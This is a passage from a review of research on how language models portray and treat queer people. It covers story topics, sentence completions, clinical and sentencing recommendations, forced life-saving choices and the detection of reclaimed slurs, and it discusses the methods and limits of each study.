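The divergence is 0 if the groups discuss the same topics equally often and 1 if they have no topics in common. Suppose 90% of straight characters' holiday conversations are about plans and 10% are about family conflict, while queer characters' conversations are split evenly. The divergence is then about 0.15.

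The divergence between queer characters and each of the other groups was statistically significant in every model and setting. With this much text, though, even a trivial difference would be significant, and the scores can't be compared between settings because each has its own topics. The topics in the simulated medical conversations do suggest a real problem, since queer patients' conversations more often turned to sexual health or transition, while other patients discussed a wider range of complaints. The letters of recommendation shared many topics across all three groups, so models can mention an identity without making it the subject.

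In the third method, LGBTQ+ annotators read 204 conversations from each of two models, with the identity terms hidden, and guessed whether the character was queer. The researchers then estimated how many texts contained a recognisable signal, assuming that annotators would be right half the time when there was none. They estimated that 38% of queer characters' texts from Gemma and 74% from Llama contained a signal, and annotators recognised almost all of those.

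A character can be recognisably queer without being stereotyped. A gay man who mentions his husband reveals his sexuality, just as a straight man does by mentioning his wife. The annotation study therefore shows how often a character's identity is recognisable, while the topics are better evidence of whether that identity dominates the conversation.

### Sentiment, regard, toxicity and diversity

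Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026), in *QueerGen*, compared the same three kinds of identity in much shorter texts. They gave 14 models 3,100 unfinished sentences, such as "The bisexual neighbor was hired as a", and collected one word from each model to complete each sentence. They then scored the completions in four ways:

- **Sentiment** is how positive or negative the added word is, from −1 to 1, according to a dictionary-based program called VADER.
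- **Regard** is how favourably a sentence presents the person in it. A trained classifier estimates how likely the portrayal is to be negative, neutral or positive.
- **Toxicity** is the average of five scores from Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates whether text contains threats, insults and other abuse.
- **Diversity** is the number of different words among 100 completions. If a model answers "teacher" 60 times and gives 40 other words once each, its diversity is 41%.

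Sentiment and regard scores can differ. When GPT-4o used "prostitute" to complete a sentence about how a classmate earned a living, the sentiment score was 0, or neutral, but the regard classifier rated the sentence as negative with 99% probability. The regard classifier also makes mistakes. It gave a 95% probability of negative regard to a sentence that DeepSeek R1 completed with "androgynous", even though the researchers had hidden the word "genderqueer" from the classifier.

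In the older masked models, BERT and RoBERTa, completions about queer people generally had the lowest sentiment and the highest toxicity. Open autoregressive models, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 3, had smaller and less consistent gaps in toxicity. The closed models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with their smaller versions, tended to produce more toxic completions when the sentence gave no identity. But completions from the two larger closed models still showed the most negative regard for queer people, so the choice of measure affects which group seems worst off.

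The closed models also tended to use a narrower vocabulary for queer people, even though each batch of 100 queer sentences mixed up to 20 identity terms, which should have made the completions more varied. Sosto and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more cautious around sensitive identity words. That would explain how the completions could become both less hostile and more repetitive, but the study didn't compare the same model before and after such training.

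One-word completions are also an unusual task for a chatbot. For their main results, the researchers used only each model's most likely word. When they looked at the five most likely words, they often found less biased alternatives, so the main results may overstate the bias across a model's range of answers.

### Newer models and other languages

Newer chatbots can write a pleasant story about a same-sex couple, but the story may still be formulaic. In *Safe but scripted*, Lai (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 ten prompts about everyday romance, each in versions for two men, two women, and a man and a woman. The 120 stories contained no overt bias, such as treating a couple as less than a real couple.

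The differences were in the plots. Stories about two women presented the relationship as an emotional refuge, stories about two men had them building a future together, and stories about a man and a woman followed a traditional pattern. Lai calls this "benevolent stereotyping". Forty stories for each kind of couple are too few to establish how common these scripts are, and interpreting themes is subjective. Hiding the names and pronouns would be a useful way to test whether other readers could tell which kind of couple a story was about.

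For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as being nonbinary, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. Three models, two of which had also written stories for the study, then extracted the character's other traits from each story.

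The researchers looked for traits that appeared together unusually often. Their measure, called lift, is

lift(*a*, *b*) = P(*b* | *a*) / P(*b*).

If 10% of all characters worked in the arts but 30% of nonbinary characters did, the lift would be 3. The main analysis kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. A panel of 247 people in the UK then rated from 1 to 5 whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and said separately whether they thought it was common in reality. About eight people rated each association.

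| Trait in the prompt | Trait the models added | Models, out of 23 | Mean harm rating | Common in reality, according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary | Works in the arts | 23 | 3.88 | Yes |
| Nonbinary | Bisexual | 10 | 4.14 | Yes |
| Nonbinary | Student | 3 | 4.14 | Yes |
| Pansexual | In a domestic partnership | 4 | 3.75 | No |
| Transgender | Bisexual | 1 | 4.00 | No majority |
| Heterosexual | Homeowner | 15 | 1.50 | Yes |

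Every model linked nonbinary characters to the arts, so choosing a different chatbot wouldn't avoid this stereotype. More capable models tended to produce slightly more harmful associations overall. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, the question-answering benchmark discussed in the previous section, but it produced harmful associations in its stories.

The last row shows a weakness in rating associations one at a time. Raters saw no harm in straight characters owning their homes. But if models describe straight characters as homeowners unusually often, they describe other characters that way less often, and raters might have judged that differently.

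Stereotypes also varied by language. When a model produced a harmful association, about half the time it did so in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models linked asexuality to South Asian people. Testing a chatbot only in English would therefore miss many stereotypes that it produces in Hindi or Dutch.

The prompts probably made some associations more common than they would be in ordinary use, because they called for many details about the character's background and included sexual orientation as a suggestion. The figures for transgender people may instead be too low, because stories rarely state whether a character is transgender or cisgender, and the models used to label the stories usually output "unknown".

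### Medical and legal terms in 94% of answers

In October 2026, the LGBTQIA+ newsletter QueerAF published an investigation into how chatbots describe transgender people. Parsons (2026), in *Revealed*, reports that QueerAF and the researcher Chloe Turner put 168 questions to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT and received 504 answers. The questions drew on a survey of the newsletter's readers and covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics. About 474 of the answers (94%) contained at least one legal or medical term.

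All three chatbots answered the question "Why are some people transgender?" with some combination of biological, psychological, developmental and social factors. Other answers cited British laws, court rulings, the National Health Service or the Cass Review, a report on gender services for young people in England.

Turner criticizes such answers for treating transgender lives as something for clinicians and courts to decide, and for neglecting what transgender people know about themselves. An answer could have this fault even if every fact in it were correct. A test for hostility would miss this kind of narrow portrayal.

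But the 94% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens, because an answer counts if it contains a single legal or medical term. Suppose each sentence has a 15% chance of containing one, independently of the others. A 20-sentence answer would then have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) of containing at least one, even though 17 of its sentences would typically contain none. The claim in the article's headline, that these answers frame trans people as medical or legal issues, is much stronger than the claim that they contain such a term.

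The language of the answers also depends on the questions. An answer about healthcare or policy should usually contain medical or legal terms, and a question about causes is likely to prompt a scientific reply. In its answer about causes, ChatGPT also wrote that being transgender isn't generally a voluntary choice or the result of poor parenting, so scientific language can help to counter prejudice.

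The figure is best read as showing that nearly all answers to this set of questions contained these terms. The more serious claim is that chatbots used them even when asked about something else. A separate percentage for questions about friendship, art or everyday life would test that claim, especially if compared with the percentage for matching questions about cisgender people.

### When hardship becomes a stereotype

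The main objection to many of these findings is that hardship is part of many queer lives. A model that never mentioned discrimination would be misleading, and a queer reader might want a story about rejection. *Unequal Voices* accepts this and allows portrayals to differ where the differences are documented in people's lives. It expects portrayals to be similar in neutral situations, such as a chat about work, where people mostly talk about deadlines and colleagues.

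This is a sensible starting point, but no situation is entirely neutral. For example, a gay man whose family rejects him may well think of that first when he thinks about the holidays. A better test is how often the subject comes up across many stories. If 30% of gay men had family conflict over their sexuality during the holidays, a model that mentioned it in 30 of 100 stories would be realistic. Mentioning it in 80 would be stereotyping, and never mentioning it would leave out a common experience. None of these studies compares its stories with such a figure. The raters in Le Jeune and colleagues' study only gave their opinions about what is common.

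A portrayal can accurately reflect how common a trait is and still be harmful. In many of their answers, raters judged the link between nonbinary people and the arts to be both common in reality and harmful. The rest of the story also matters, since a lesbian engineer who faces prejudice and solves a difficult problem is a fuller character than one who only suffers. So does the user's request, because asking for a coming-out story makes hardship relevant in a way that asking for a detective story does not.

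### Rewriting the text or changing the prompt

In *Queer People are People First*, Dhingra, Jayashanker and colleagues (2023) tried to make descriptions more respectful without removing the hardship. They took about 200 short biographies from Wikipedia, hid the names and made the wording gender-neutral. They then told a GPT-3.5 model that the person was a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man or a lesbian woman, and asked it for two more lines.

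In descriptions of a businessperson, the model called the straight man successful and the straight woman prominent in business. It began the gay man's description by mentioning discrimination, and gave the lesbian woman charity work and LGBTQ+ advocacy but no business success. Compared with texts that stated no sexuality, regard scores were 0.31 lower for gay men and 0.27 lower for lesbians, but almost the same for straight men and women.

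To reduce the gap, the researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's decision, to find the words that lowered the regard score. They asked the model why those words might lower it, then had it use its explanation to rewrite the text. For comparison, they simply asked the model to raise the regard for the person.

| Gap in regard | Gay men | Lesbian women |
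|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Simple request | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Rewriting with SHAP | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Rewriting cut the gap by about half for gay men and by more than three quarters for lesbian women. But Dhingra and colleagues used the same classifier to select the words to change and to score the result, so the smaller gap partly shows that the model had learned to avoid words this classifier scores poorly. They acknowledge that "gay" was sometimes one of those words.

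In the researchers' own example, the original text described an artist who was openly gay when homosexuality was "heavily stigmatized and criminalized". The rewritten version described him as true to himself "despite the societal norms of the time" and replaced "homoerotic" with "intimate". The regard score improved, but the text no longer mentioned that homosexuality had been a crime. Although the researchers wanted to preserve the recognition of hardship, here the method made it vaguer.

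Le Jeune and colleagues tested a simpler remedy on newer models by changing the request for a story. Asking the models to focus on fairness and objectivity had no measurable effect on the number of harmful associations. When the models were told not to rely on stereotypes, the number fell from 94 to 81, but the drop wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers don't report separate results for queer characters.

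Even a larger fall would be hard to interpret, because a model could respond to the instruction by leaving out characters' jobs, homes and relationships. There would then be fewer associations to count, but the characters would be vaguer rather than more varied.

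## Changing the identity of a patient or a defendant

When a doctor or lawyer asks a language model about a particular person, a stereotype in the answer could affect that person's treatment or sentence. Researchers usually test for this by changing the person's identity in the prompt and comparing the answers. Models have recommended needless mental health assessments for queer patients, but they have also recommended shorter sentences for queer defendants, and most models in one test chose to save queer people's lives before straight people's.

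### One patient note in four versions

One note that Chang and colleagues wrote for their medical study describes a 34-year-old man with a runny nose and a cough. Under "Sexual Activity", it mentions multiple male partners. Claude 3 Haiku reasonably listed COVID-19 as a possible cause, but justified this partly by "the patient's history of multiple male sexual partners". It also suggested checking for respiratory effects of chlamydia or gonorrhoea, which did not fit his symptoms. The answer to a matching note that didn't mention the man's sexuality contained neither error.

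This looks like a stereotype about gay men, but the two notes differ in more than the man's sexuality, because only one of them says that he has several partners. Four versions of the note would separate the possible causes:

| Version | What the note says about sexual activity |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | Multiple female partners |
| C | Multiple male partners |
| D | One male partner |

If the model suggests sexually transmitted infections for B and C but not for A or D, it is reacting to the number of partners. If it suggests them only for C and D, it is reacting to the partners' sex. Chang and colleagues compared A with C, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

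Even a difference between B and C wouldn't necessarily be bias if the man had come for preventive care, so researchers need to decide beforehand whether the answers should match. That is harder for some prompts, including one in the study that describes an asexual patient with low mood, weight gain and low libido. These could be signs of depression, an underactive thyroid or sleep apnoea, but the low libido might also be part of being asexual. A good answer would begin with a question about whether the low libido bothers the patient. A model could fail by ignoring the patient's asexuality or by treating it as an illness.

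### Similar error rates, different errors

Chang and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, sorted their prompts by whether medicine has a known history of bias on the subject and whether the patient's identity should affect care. The table shows the 21 prompts that mention an LGBTQIA+ identity, with an example of each kind.

| Should identity affect care? | Known history of bias | No known history of bias |
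|---|---|---|
| No | 4 (whether lesbians need cervical screening) | 4 (a gay man with a cold) |
| Possibly | 2 (hair loss in a trans woman) | None |
| Yes | 11 (preventive care for a man who has sex with men) | None |

Of the 21 prompts that mention an LGBTQIA+ identity, 17 have a comparison prompt without one. The other four had no realistic counterpart. Identity should affect care in more than half of the 21, so the study tests models' knowledge of queer health at least as much as their stereotyping.

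The researchers gave each prompt once to the May 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and Secure GPT, a private GPT-4-based tool for Stanford's medical staff. Two medically trained reviewers judged each answer without knowing which model had written it, and a third settled disagreements. They called an answer inappropriate if it was unsafe, inaccurate, biased or a breach of privacy.

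Depending on the model, 43–62% of answers were inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and 47–65% when it didn't, so these models were unreliable either way. The similar percentages are weak evidence of equal treatment, because with 21 prompts in one group and 17 in the other, a model's two percentages could easily differ by 20 or 30 points by chance.

Models tended to misstate clinical guidelines when prompts mentioned no LGBTQIA+ identity, while answers to prompts that did mention one were more often illogical or missed a recommended treatment. Gemini suggested that a trans man freeze his sperm before starting testosterone, although he doesn't produce sperm. No model suggested doxycycline, an antibiotic that can prevent some sexually transmitted infections, for a bisexual man who had recently had sex without a condom. One answer told a gay man with a cold to "be honest"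 about his symptoms, but the answer about a man whose sexuality wasn't stated didn't include this advice.

A single count of inappropriate answers gives every error the same weight. *HALF* (2025) proposes weighting bias by how much harm it could do, and sorts nine areas of use into severe, moderate and mild tiers. The Stanford answers suggest that weights would be useful within medicine too, since leaving out one of several screening options is less serious than a wrong diagnosis.

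Some of what looks like prejudice may be a more general fault, since models often built their answers around whatever the note mentioned, especially near the beginning. In another note, a healthy 19-year-old who came for a sports check-up was interested in a career in cardiology, and GPT-4o recommended a heart test partly because of that interest. A useful control would add an irrelevant detail unrelated to identity and check whether it changes the answer as much as the word "gay" does.

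Chang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for opening every case with the patient's identity, as in "a 34-year-old lesbian patient". Doctors don't usually write this way unless the identity matters medically, so these tests may exaggerate how much a patient's identity would affect a model's response to a real record.

### Mental health assessments in emergency cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the largest study of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, changing the patient's identity or social circumstances but not the symptoms, and collected over 1.7 million answers. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, unhoused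 or LGBTQIA+, even when these weren't clinically necessary.

This study is the source of the earlier figure that models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times too often, but accounts differ on what that rate is compared with. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* compares the recommendations with what was clinically indicated, as Chang and colleagues do. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* instead compares them with recommendations for other groups.

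Most accounts of the six-to-seven-fold figure use clinical need as the baseline, so it shouldn't be read as the effect of the label alone. Suppose doctors think that 5% of patients need an assessment, and a model recommends one for 25% of patients with no stated identity and 33% of gay patients. The rate for gay patients is 6.6 times what the doctors consider appropriate, but only 1.3 times the model's rate for patients with no stated identity. Most of the excess would then come from the model recommending too many assessments for everyone. If the model's rate for patients with no stated identity were 5%, almost all of the excess for gay patients would come from the label.

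*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found no improvement in the newer GPT-5. The study used 500 emergency cases and 32 labels, presenting each case once with every label and once without any. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, whatever the reason for the patient's visit. GPT-4o had recommended it in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups. The GPT-5 result doesn't show how much the label added, because that depends on how often the model recommended screening for the same patients without a label.

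Two studies of narrower medical problems found smaller effects, in opposite directions. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* collected 136,000 answers from ten models about patients with bowel complaints. The odds that the models recommended a mental health assessment were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women as for the control group, and 1.44 times as high for Black transgender men. If the control rate were 20%, odds 1.50 times as high would mean a rate of about 27%.

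Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, tested twelve models on 100 invented cases of dizziness, asking each question ten times. The models were 12.2 percentage points *less* likely to recommend a mental health referral when the patient was labeled a Black transgender woman than when the same case had no label.

| Study | Cases | Models | Result for mental health recommendations |
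|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, *Nature Medicine* | 1,000 emergencies | 9 | Six to seven times the appropriate rate for LGBTQIA+ patients |
| Omar and colleagues | 500 emergencies | GPT-5 | 100% for several LGBTQIA+ labels |
| *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* | Bowel complaints | 10 | Odds 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women |
| Tessler and colleagues | 100 cases of dizziness | 12 | 12.2 points lower for Black transgender women |

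So we can't safely say that models always send queer patients for mental health assessments. The two narrower studies used different models and different symptoms, and either difference could explain the reversal. If a developer responded to the emergency results by making a model recommend fewer assessments for transgender patients, its answers about dizziness could get worse.

The higher rate of depression among queer people could justify asking a few more questions, but not recommending screening in every case or several times as often as doctors consider appropriate. An unnecessary assessment can delay other care and suggest to the patient that the hospital sees being queer as a mental problem. Chang and colleagues cite a survey in which 18% of LGBTQIA+ people had avoided care because they feared mistreatment.

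Instructions in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases, according to UCSF CODEX. Tessler and colleagues found that clearer diagnostic information also shrank the gaps, which suggests that an identity label has the most influence when the symptoms are ambiguous.

### Shorter recommended sentences

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that six models, on average, recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ ones. The study collected 3,236 usable sentencing recommendations, varying the defendant's sexual orientation along with the offence, the jurisdiction and the instructions.

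The gap was concentrated in cases where sexual orientation was relevant to the context, so the average probably describes few individual cases well. Suppose half the cases are burglaries, for which a model recommends 24 months whatever the defendant's orientation. The other half are fights outside a gay bar, for which it recommends 40 months for a straight man and 34 for a gay man. The gap is zero for the burglaries and six months for the fights, so the three-month average describes neither.

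An identity swap is also hardest to interpret in cases like the fight, because changing the defendant's orientation can change what seems to have happened. Readers may suspect a straight man who attacks someone outside a gay bar of a hate crime, and may suppose that a gay man was responding to abuse. Motive can legitimately affect sentencing. As in medicine, researchers have to settle beforehand whether the answers should match, which they can do here by stating the same motive in every version. If the answers still differed, orientation itself would be the likelier cause.

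A version that doesn't mention orientation would also help, because without one it is hard to tell whether models are lenient towards queer defendants or harsh towards straight ones. People rarely mention that a defendant is heterosexual, so doing so may suggest that sexuality played a part in the crime.

None of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation, so a lawyer who checked only the stated reasons would have found nothing wrong. A doctor, by contrast, could have seen the mistake in Claude 3 Haiku's answer about the man with a cold. Finding the sentencing gap requires comparing recommendations for defendants who differ only in orientation. Adding general legal principles to the prompt reduced the gap but did not remove it.

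Giving queer defendants lighter sentences is still unfair, since straight defendants would serve longer for the same conduct. It may also leave some queer victims with less protection, for example when a man who assaults his husband gets a lighter sentence.

### Choosing whose life to save

A third kind of test makes a model choose directly between groups. The pseudonymous researcher Arctotherium (2025) reported that most of the language models he tested consistently chose to save queer and transgender people from terminal illness over straight and cisgender people.

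He used a method that the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, had published that February. A model chooses thousands of times between outcomes such as saving a certain number of people from one group and saving a different number from another. A program then assigns each outcome a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to choose. In simplified form, the utility of saving *N* people from group *g* is

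*U* = *a*₍g₎ + *b* ln *N*,

where *a*₍g₎ captures the preference for the group and *b* captures how much the number of people matters. For groups 1 and 2, the "exchange rate" is the ratio of numbers at which the two utilities are equal:

*N*₂ / *N*₁ = e^((*a*₁ − *a*₂) / *b*).

Statement, a news site with an openly political slant, gives these rates for GPT-5 in *Are AI models racist?* The right-hand column divides each rate by the rate for heterosexual people.

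| Group | Value relative to bisexual people | Value relative to heterosexual people |
|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Bisexual | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Lesbian | 1.06 | 1.66 |
| Transgender | 1.18 | 1.84 |
| Queer | 1.27 | 1.98 |

Taking this rate literally, to mean that GPT-5 would be indifferent between saving 100 queer people and saving 198 heterosexual ones, reads far too much into the answers. Under the formula, a rate can be large either because the model strongly prefers one group or because it hardly responds to the number of people. If *a*₁ − *a*₂ is 0.1, the rate is about 1.6 when *b* is 0.2 and about 7.4 when *b* is 0.05.

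The groups also overlap, since lesbians and bisexual people are also queer. It makes little sense to value a queer person more than a lesbian, but a model could respond more favourably to the word "queer" than to the word "lesbian". The ranking may therefore reflect how the model responds to these words more than how it values the people they describe, like the WinoQueer scores that changed when researchers shortened "pansexual" to "pan".

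The format also doesn't let a model answer that the groups should have an equal chance, and few people would ever ask one to ration a cure by sexuality. When a critic rephrased the original questions about nationality and religion, GPT-4o's preferences became much weaker. One of the method's developers has said that letting models reason before answering brings the rates much closer to 1. No one seems to have run either check on sexuality.

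Newer tests use a somewhat better procedure. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It presents each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option produces ties instead of a false preference. It also has the model give a brief reason before choosing. But it discards refusals and turns off the models' extended reasoning. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries, not sexual orientations, so it can't show whether GPT-5's pattern persists in newer models.

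These tests are reasonable evidence that many models favour queer people when forced to choose between bare labels, but poor evidence of what the same models would do with a patient's full record.

### Why the results point in different directions

A single association may explain both the medical and the sentencing results, even though they seem to conflict. A model that links being queer with distress or disadvantage might recommend more mental health care for a queer patient, a lighter sentence for a queer defendant and an earlier rescue for a queer person who is dying. That could be unhelpful to the patient but favourable to the defendant. The same association would also fit the stories in which chatbots gave queer characters lives full of struggle.

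The two narrower medical studies offer some support for this. Models recommended more mental health assessments for unhoused patients and some transgender patients in the study of bowel complaints, and fewer for both groups in the study of dizziness. So in each study the models treated a transgender label somewhat like a sign of hardship. However, the transgender patients in these results were all Black, so race may have contributed, and the idea doesn't explain why recommendations rose for bowel complaints but fell for dizziness. Researchers could test it by giving straight patients and defendants a comparable hardship and checking whether the gap closes.

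Medical text is another possible source. If articles mention queer patients mainly when discussing depression or HIV, a model will learn to associate queer people with those conditions, just as the model in the neighbour example associated gay people with flamboyance. This is plausible for the mental health results, but none of these studies tested it by changing the medical text in a model's training data. Learned associations are a weaker explanation for the sentencing results, because courts have often treated queer defendants worse. The Death Penalty Information Center describes the case of Wanda Jean Allen, who killed her girlfriend. Prosecutors presented her as the "man" in the relationship, and the state executed her in 2001. A model that simply copied such cases would recommend harsher sentences for queer defendants. News reports about attacks on queer people could have the opposite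 effect if a model learned from them to associate queer people with being victims.

Preference training could also produce leniency if raters reward answers that avoid any appearance of prejudice. But such training has sometimes increased negative portrayals of transgender people, so its effect on sentencing isn't obvious. Testing this would require giving the same cases to the same model before and after preference training, which none of these studies did.

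Researchers have tested the effect of artificial prompts most thoroughly. Clearer symptoms reduced the gaps in the dizziness cases, the sentencing gap depended on context, and rewording the prompts weakened the bias in the forced choices about nationality. These results suggest that identity has an exaggerated effect when a short prompt gives only a label and little other detail. This helps explain the size of the gaps, but not which group they favour.

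A model's bias may not have the same direction in medical and legal uses. Lum and colleagues found that a model's gender bias in one realistic use was largely unrelated to its gender bias in another. If that is also true of sexual orientation, hospitals and courts can't rely on each other's tests for bias.

### From a recommendation to a decision

All of these studies measured what models wrote, not what happened to patients or defendants. At the time of the *Nature Medicine* study, Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* described hospital pilots as a next step for measuring the real-world effect.

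A doctor's judgement would probably reduce the harm but might not make it more equal. Suppose a model recommends unnecessary mental health assessments for 60 of 100 queer patients and 10 of 100 others, and doctors reject nine in ten of them. Six queer patients and one other patient would still have an unnecessary assessment, which is the same ratio as before. Doctors could narrow that ratio by being more sceptical of recommendations that seem to be based on a patient's identity, or widen it if they share the stereotype behind those recommendations. Missing recommendations are harder to correct, because a doctor who doesn't know about preventive doxycycline won't notice that the answer leaves it out.

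In court, a judge also hears from lawyers, has to follow sentencing law and may be prejudiced. A lenient model would not necessarily offset a judge's prejudice, because it might shorten sentences in cases where the judge was already fair and make no difference in cases where the judge was prejudiced.

The simplest safeguard for sentencing is to leave sexual orientation out of the prompt unless it is legally relevant. *No Pride, All Prejudice* (Stamp, 2023) similarly argues that US courts should exclude evidence of a defendant's orientation when its only purpose is to prejudice the jury. Leaving orientation out of the prompt wouldn't work perfectly, since a case file may still mention a man's husband. In medicine, it would remove information a doctor sometimes needs. Deleting the partners' sex from the note would prevent the mistake about the man with a cold, but if he came back for preventive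 care, the model could no longer tell which tests he should have.

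## Content moderation and reclaimed words

A doctor can disregard a bad recommendation, but a moderation system can remove a post before anyone has read it. Social media companies use automated detectors to find hate speech and other abuse, and these detectors can mistake queer people's talk about themselves for abuse. Reclaimed slurs are a hard case. These are words such as "queer" that began as insults and that some members of the group now use with pride or affection. (Developers also use such detectors to filter training data, where the same mistakes remove queer text from a corpus.)

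### How a detector learns that a word means abuse

To build a detector, developers have people label posts as abusive or not, then train a model to predict the labels. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training posts contain an anti-gay slur, and the labellers mark 90% of those posts as abusive, compared with 10% of the rest. The detector learns to treat the slur as a strong sign of abuse. Only 100 posts use the word harmlessly, so the detector has few examples from which to learn the exceptions. The same can happen with an ordinary identity word that people often use as an insult, such as "gay".

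Suppose the finished detector flags 90% of the abusive posts that contain the slur and 60% of the harmless ones. A company uses it on a general platform, where 800 of 1,000 posts with the slur are abusive, and on a queer forum, where only 100 of 1,000 are.

| | General platform | Queer forum |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts flagged | 720 of 800 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 120 of 200 | 540 of 900 |
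| Recall (share of abusive posts flagged) | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate (share of harmless posts flagged) | 60% | 60% |
| Precision (share of flagged posts that are abusive) | 86% | 14% |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.25 |

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. The detector distinguishes abuse from harmless talk equally well in both places, but six of every seven posts it flags on the forum are harmless. Precision and F1 therefore depend partly on how common abuse is, which matters when interpreting the main study of reclaimed queer slurs.

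### Slurs in posts by nonbinary Twitter users

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people with nonbinary pronouns in their profiles. They picked tweets that seemed to use a slur harmlessly but that an existing detector, Detoxify, rated as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with gaps to make 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important", and filled each gap in turn with eight words, ranging from "queer" and "femboy" to slurs that remain very offensive.

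Two of six transgender and nonbinary annotators read each text and judged it twice, once as if its author belonged to the group the slur targets and once as if the author did not. They considered 15.5% of the texts harmful if written by an insider and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider. Most of the texts judged harmful from an insider aimed the slur at someone else. Texts were less likely to be judged harmful from an outsider if they quoted or discussed the slur. The study's definition of harm accounts for part of the gap, because most of its criteria apply only to outsiders.

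Dorn and colleagues tested Detoxify, Google's Perspective API and three language models that are now old. They gave the language models the same definition of harm as the annotators. These are the results for texts by insiders, first without any information about the author, and then with the author's identity and four worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Precision, no context | Recall, no context | Precision, with identity and examples | Recall, with identity and examples |
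|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 97% | 31% | 90% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19% | 90% | 40% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 65% | 32% | 28% |

A system that flagged every text would have had about 15.5% precision, so GPT-3.5's 18% is barely better. GPT-3.5 caught nearly all the harmful texts, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones.

The study emphasises that the language models' F1 was much lower for insiders (at most 0.36 without context) than for outsiders (up to 0.72). This comparison exaggerates the problem. Without context, the models were given largely the same texts and weren't told who had written them, so only the correct answers changed. Flagging texts by coin toss would give an F1 of about 0.24 for insiders and 0.62 for outsiders, because harm is much more common in the outsider set.

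The same caution applies to the claim that models did worst on 464 texts whose wording, such as "some of us", shows that the writer is an insider. GPT-3.5's precision on these texts was only 5%. But every recall figure for this group is a multiple of one fifteenth, which implies that just 15 of the 464 texts were harmful. Together, these figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless texts. That error rate is very bad, but probably no worse than its rate for insiders' texts in general.

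The results also can't show how often detectors flag ordinary queer posts, because the researchers chose tweets that Detoxify had already rated as toxic. The results are better evidence that models rely on particular words. The choice of slur to fill the gap explained at least 19% of the variation in the language models' scores without context, but at most 5% in the annotators' judgements.

### Telling the model who is speaking

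Stating that an insider wrote the post helped only a little. GPT-3.5's F1 rose from about 0.30 to 0.39, while the other two models' scores hardly changed. The paper's conclusion mentions an average fall of 19.8%, which doesn't match its table. Stating that an outsider wrote the post had a larger effect. GPT-3.5's recall rose from 64% to 80% and Llama 2's from 54% to 80%, although Mistral's fell from 32% to 20%.

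The four worked examples, each with an explanation of the right answer, improved precision for insiders in all three models. They made GPT-3.5 more lenient towards queer speakers, but its recall for outsiders dropped to 53%, meaning it missed almost half of the harmful texts by other people. Llama 2 improved for insiders without this drop, so better precision for insiders doesn't always reduce recall for outsiders.

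A platform usually doesn't know whether an author is queer. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that tries to infer this. A language model estimated from each tweet and the user's profile how likely the user was to be LGBTQ+, and a second model learned to predict these estimates. The system then combined what the second model had learned with a hate speech detector. In Italian and Spanish, it performed about as well as a strong detector that didn't use this information.

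That result gives companies little reason to guess their users' sexuality, and guessing could expose people who haven't come out. Letting users state their own identity would be safer, but abusers could lie about theirs. Group membership also doesn't guarantee that a text is harmless, since annotators still found 15.5% of insiders' texts harmful.

### Moderation by newer language models

Google is retiring Perspective API, and platforms are turning to language models that read a moderation policy written in ordinary language. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general chat models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing an anti-gay, racist or misogynist slur. The study appeared in November 2026, but the systems date from 2024 and include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models handle reclaimed slurs.

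The researchers measured the systems' agreement with community annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. Most systems did worst on the racist slur, which suggests that Black queer users could be wrongly flagged for more than one kind of reclaimed language.

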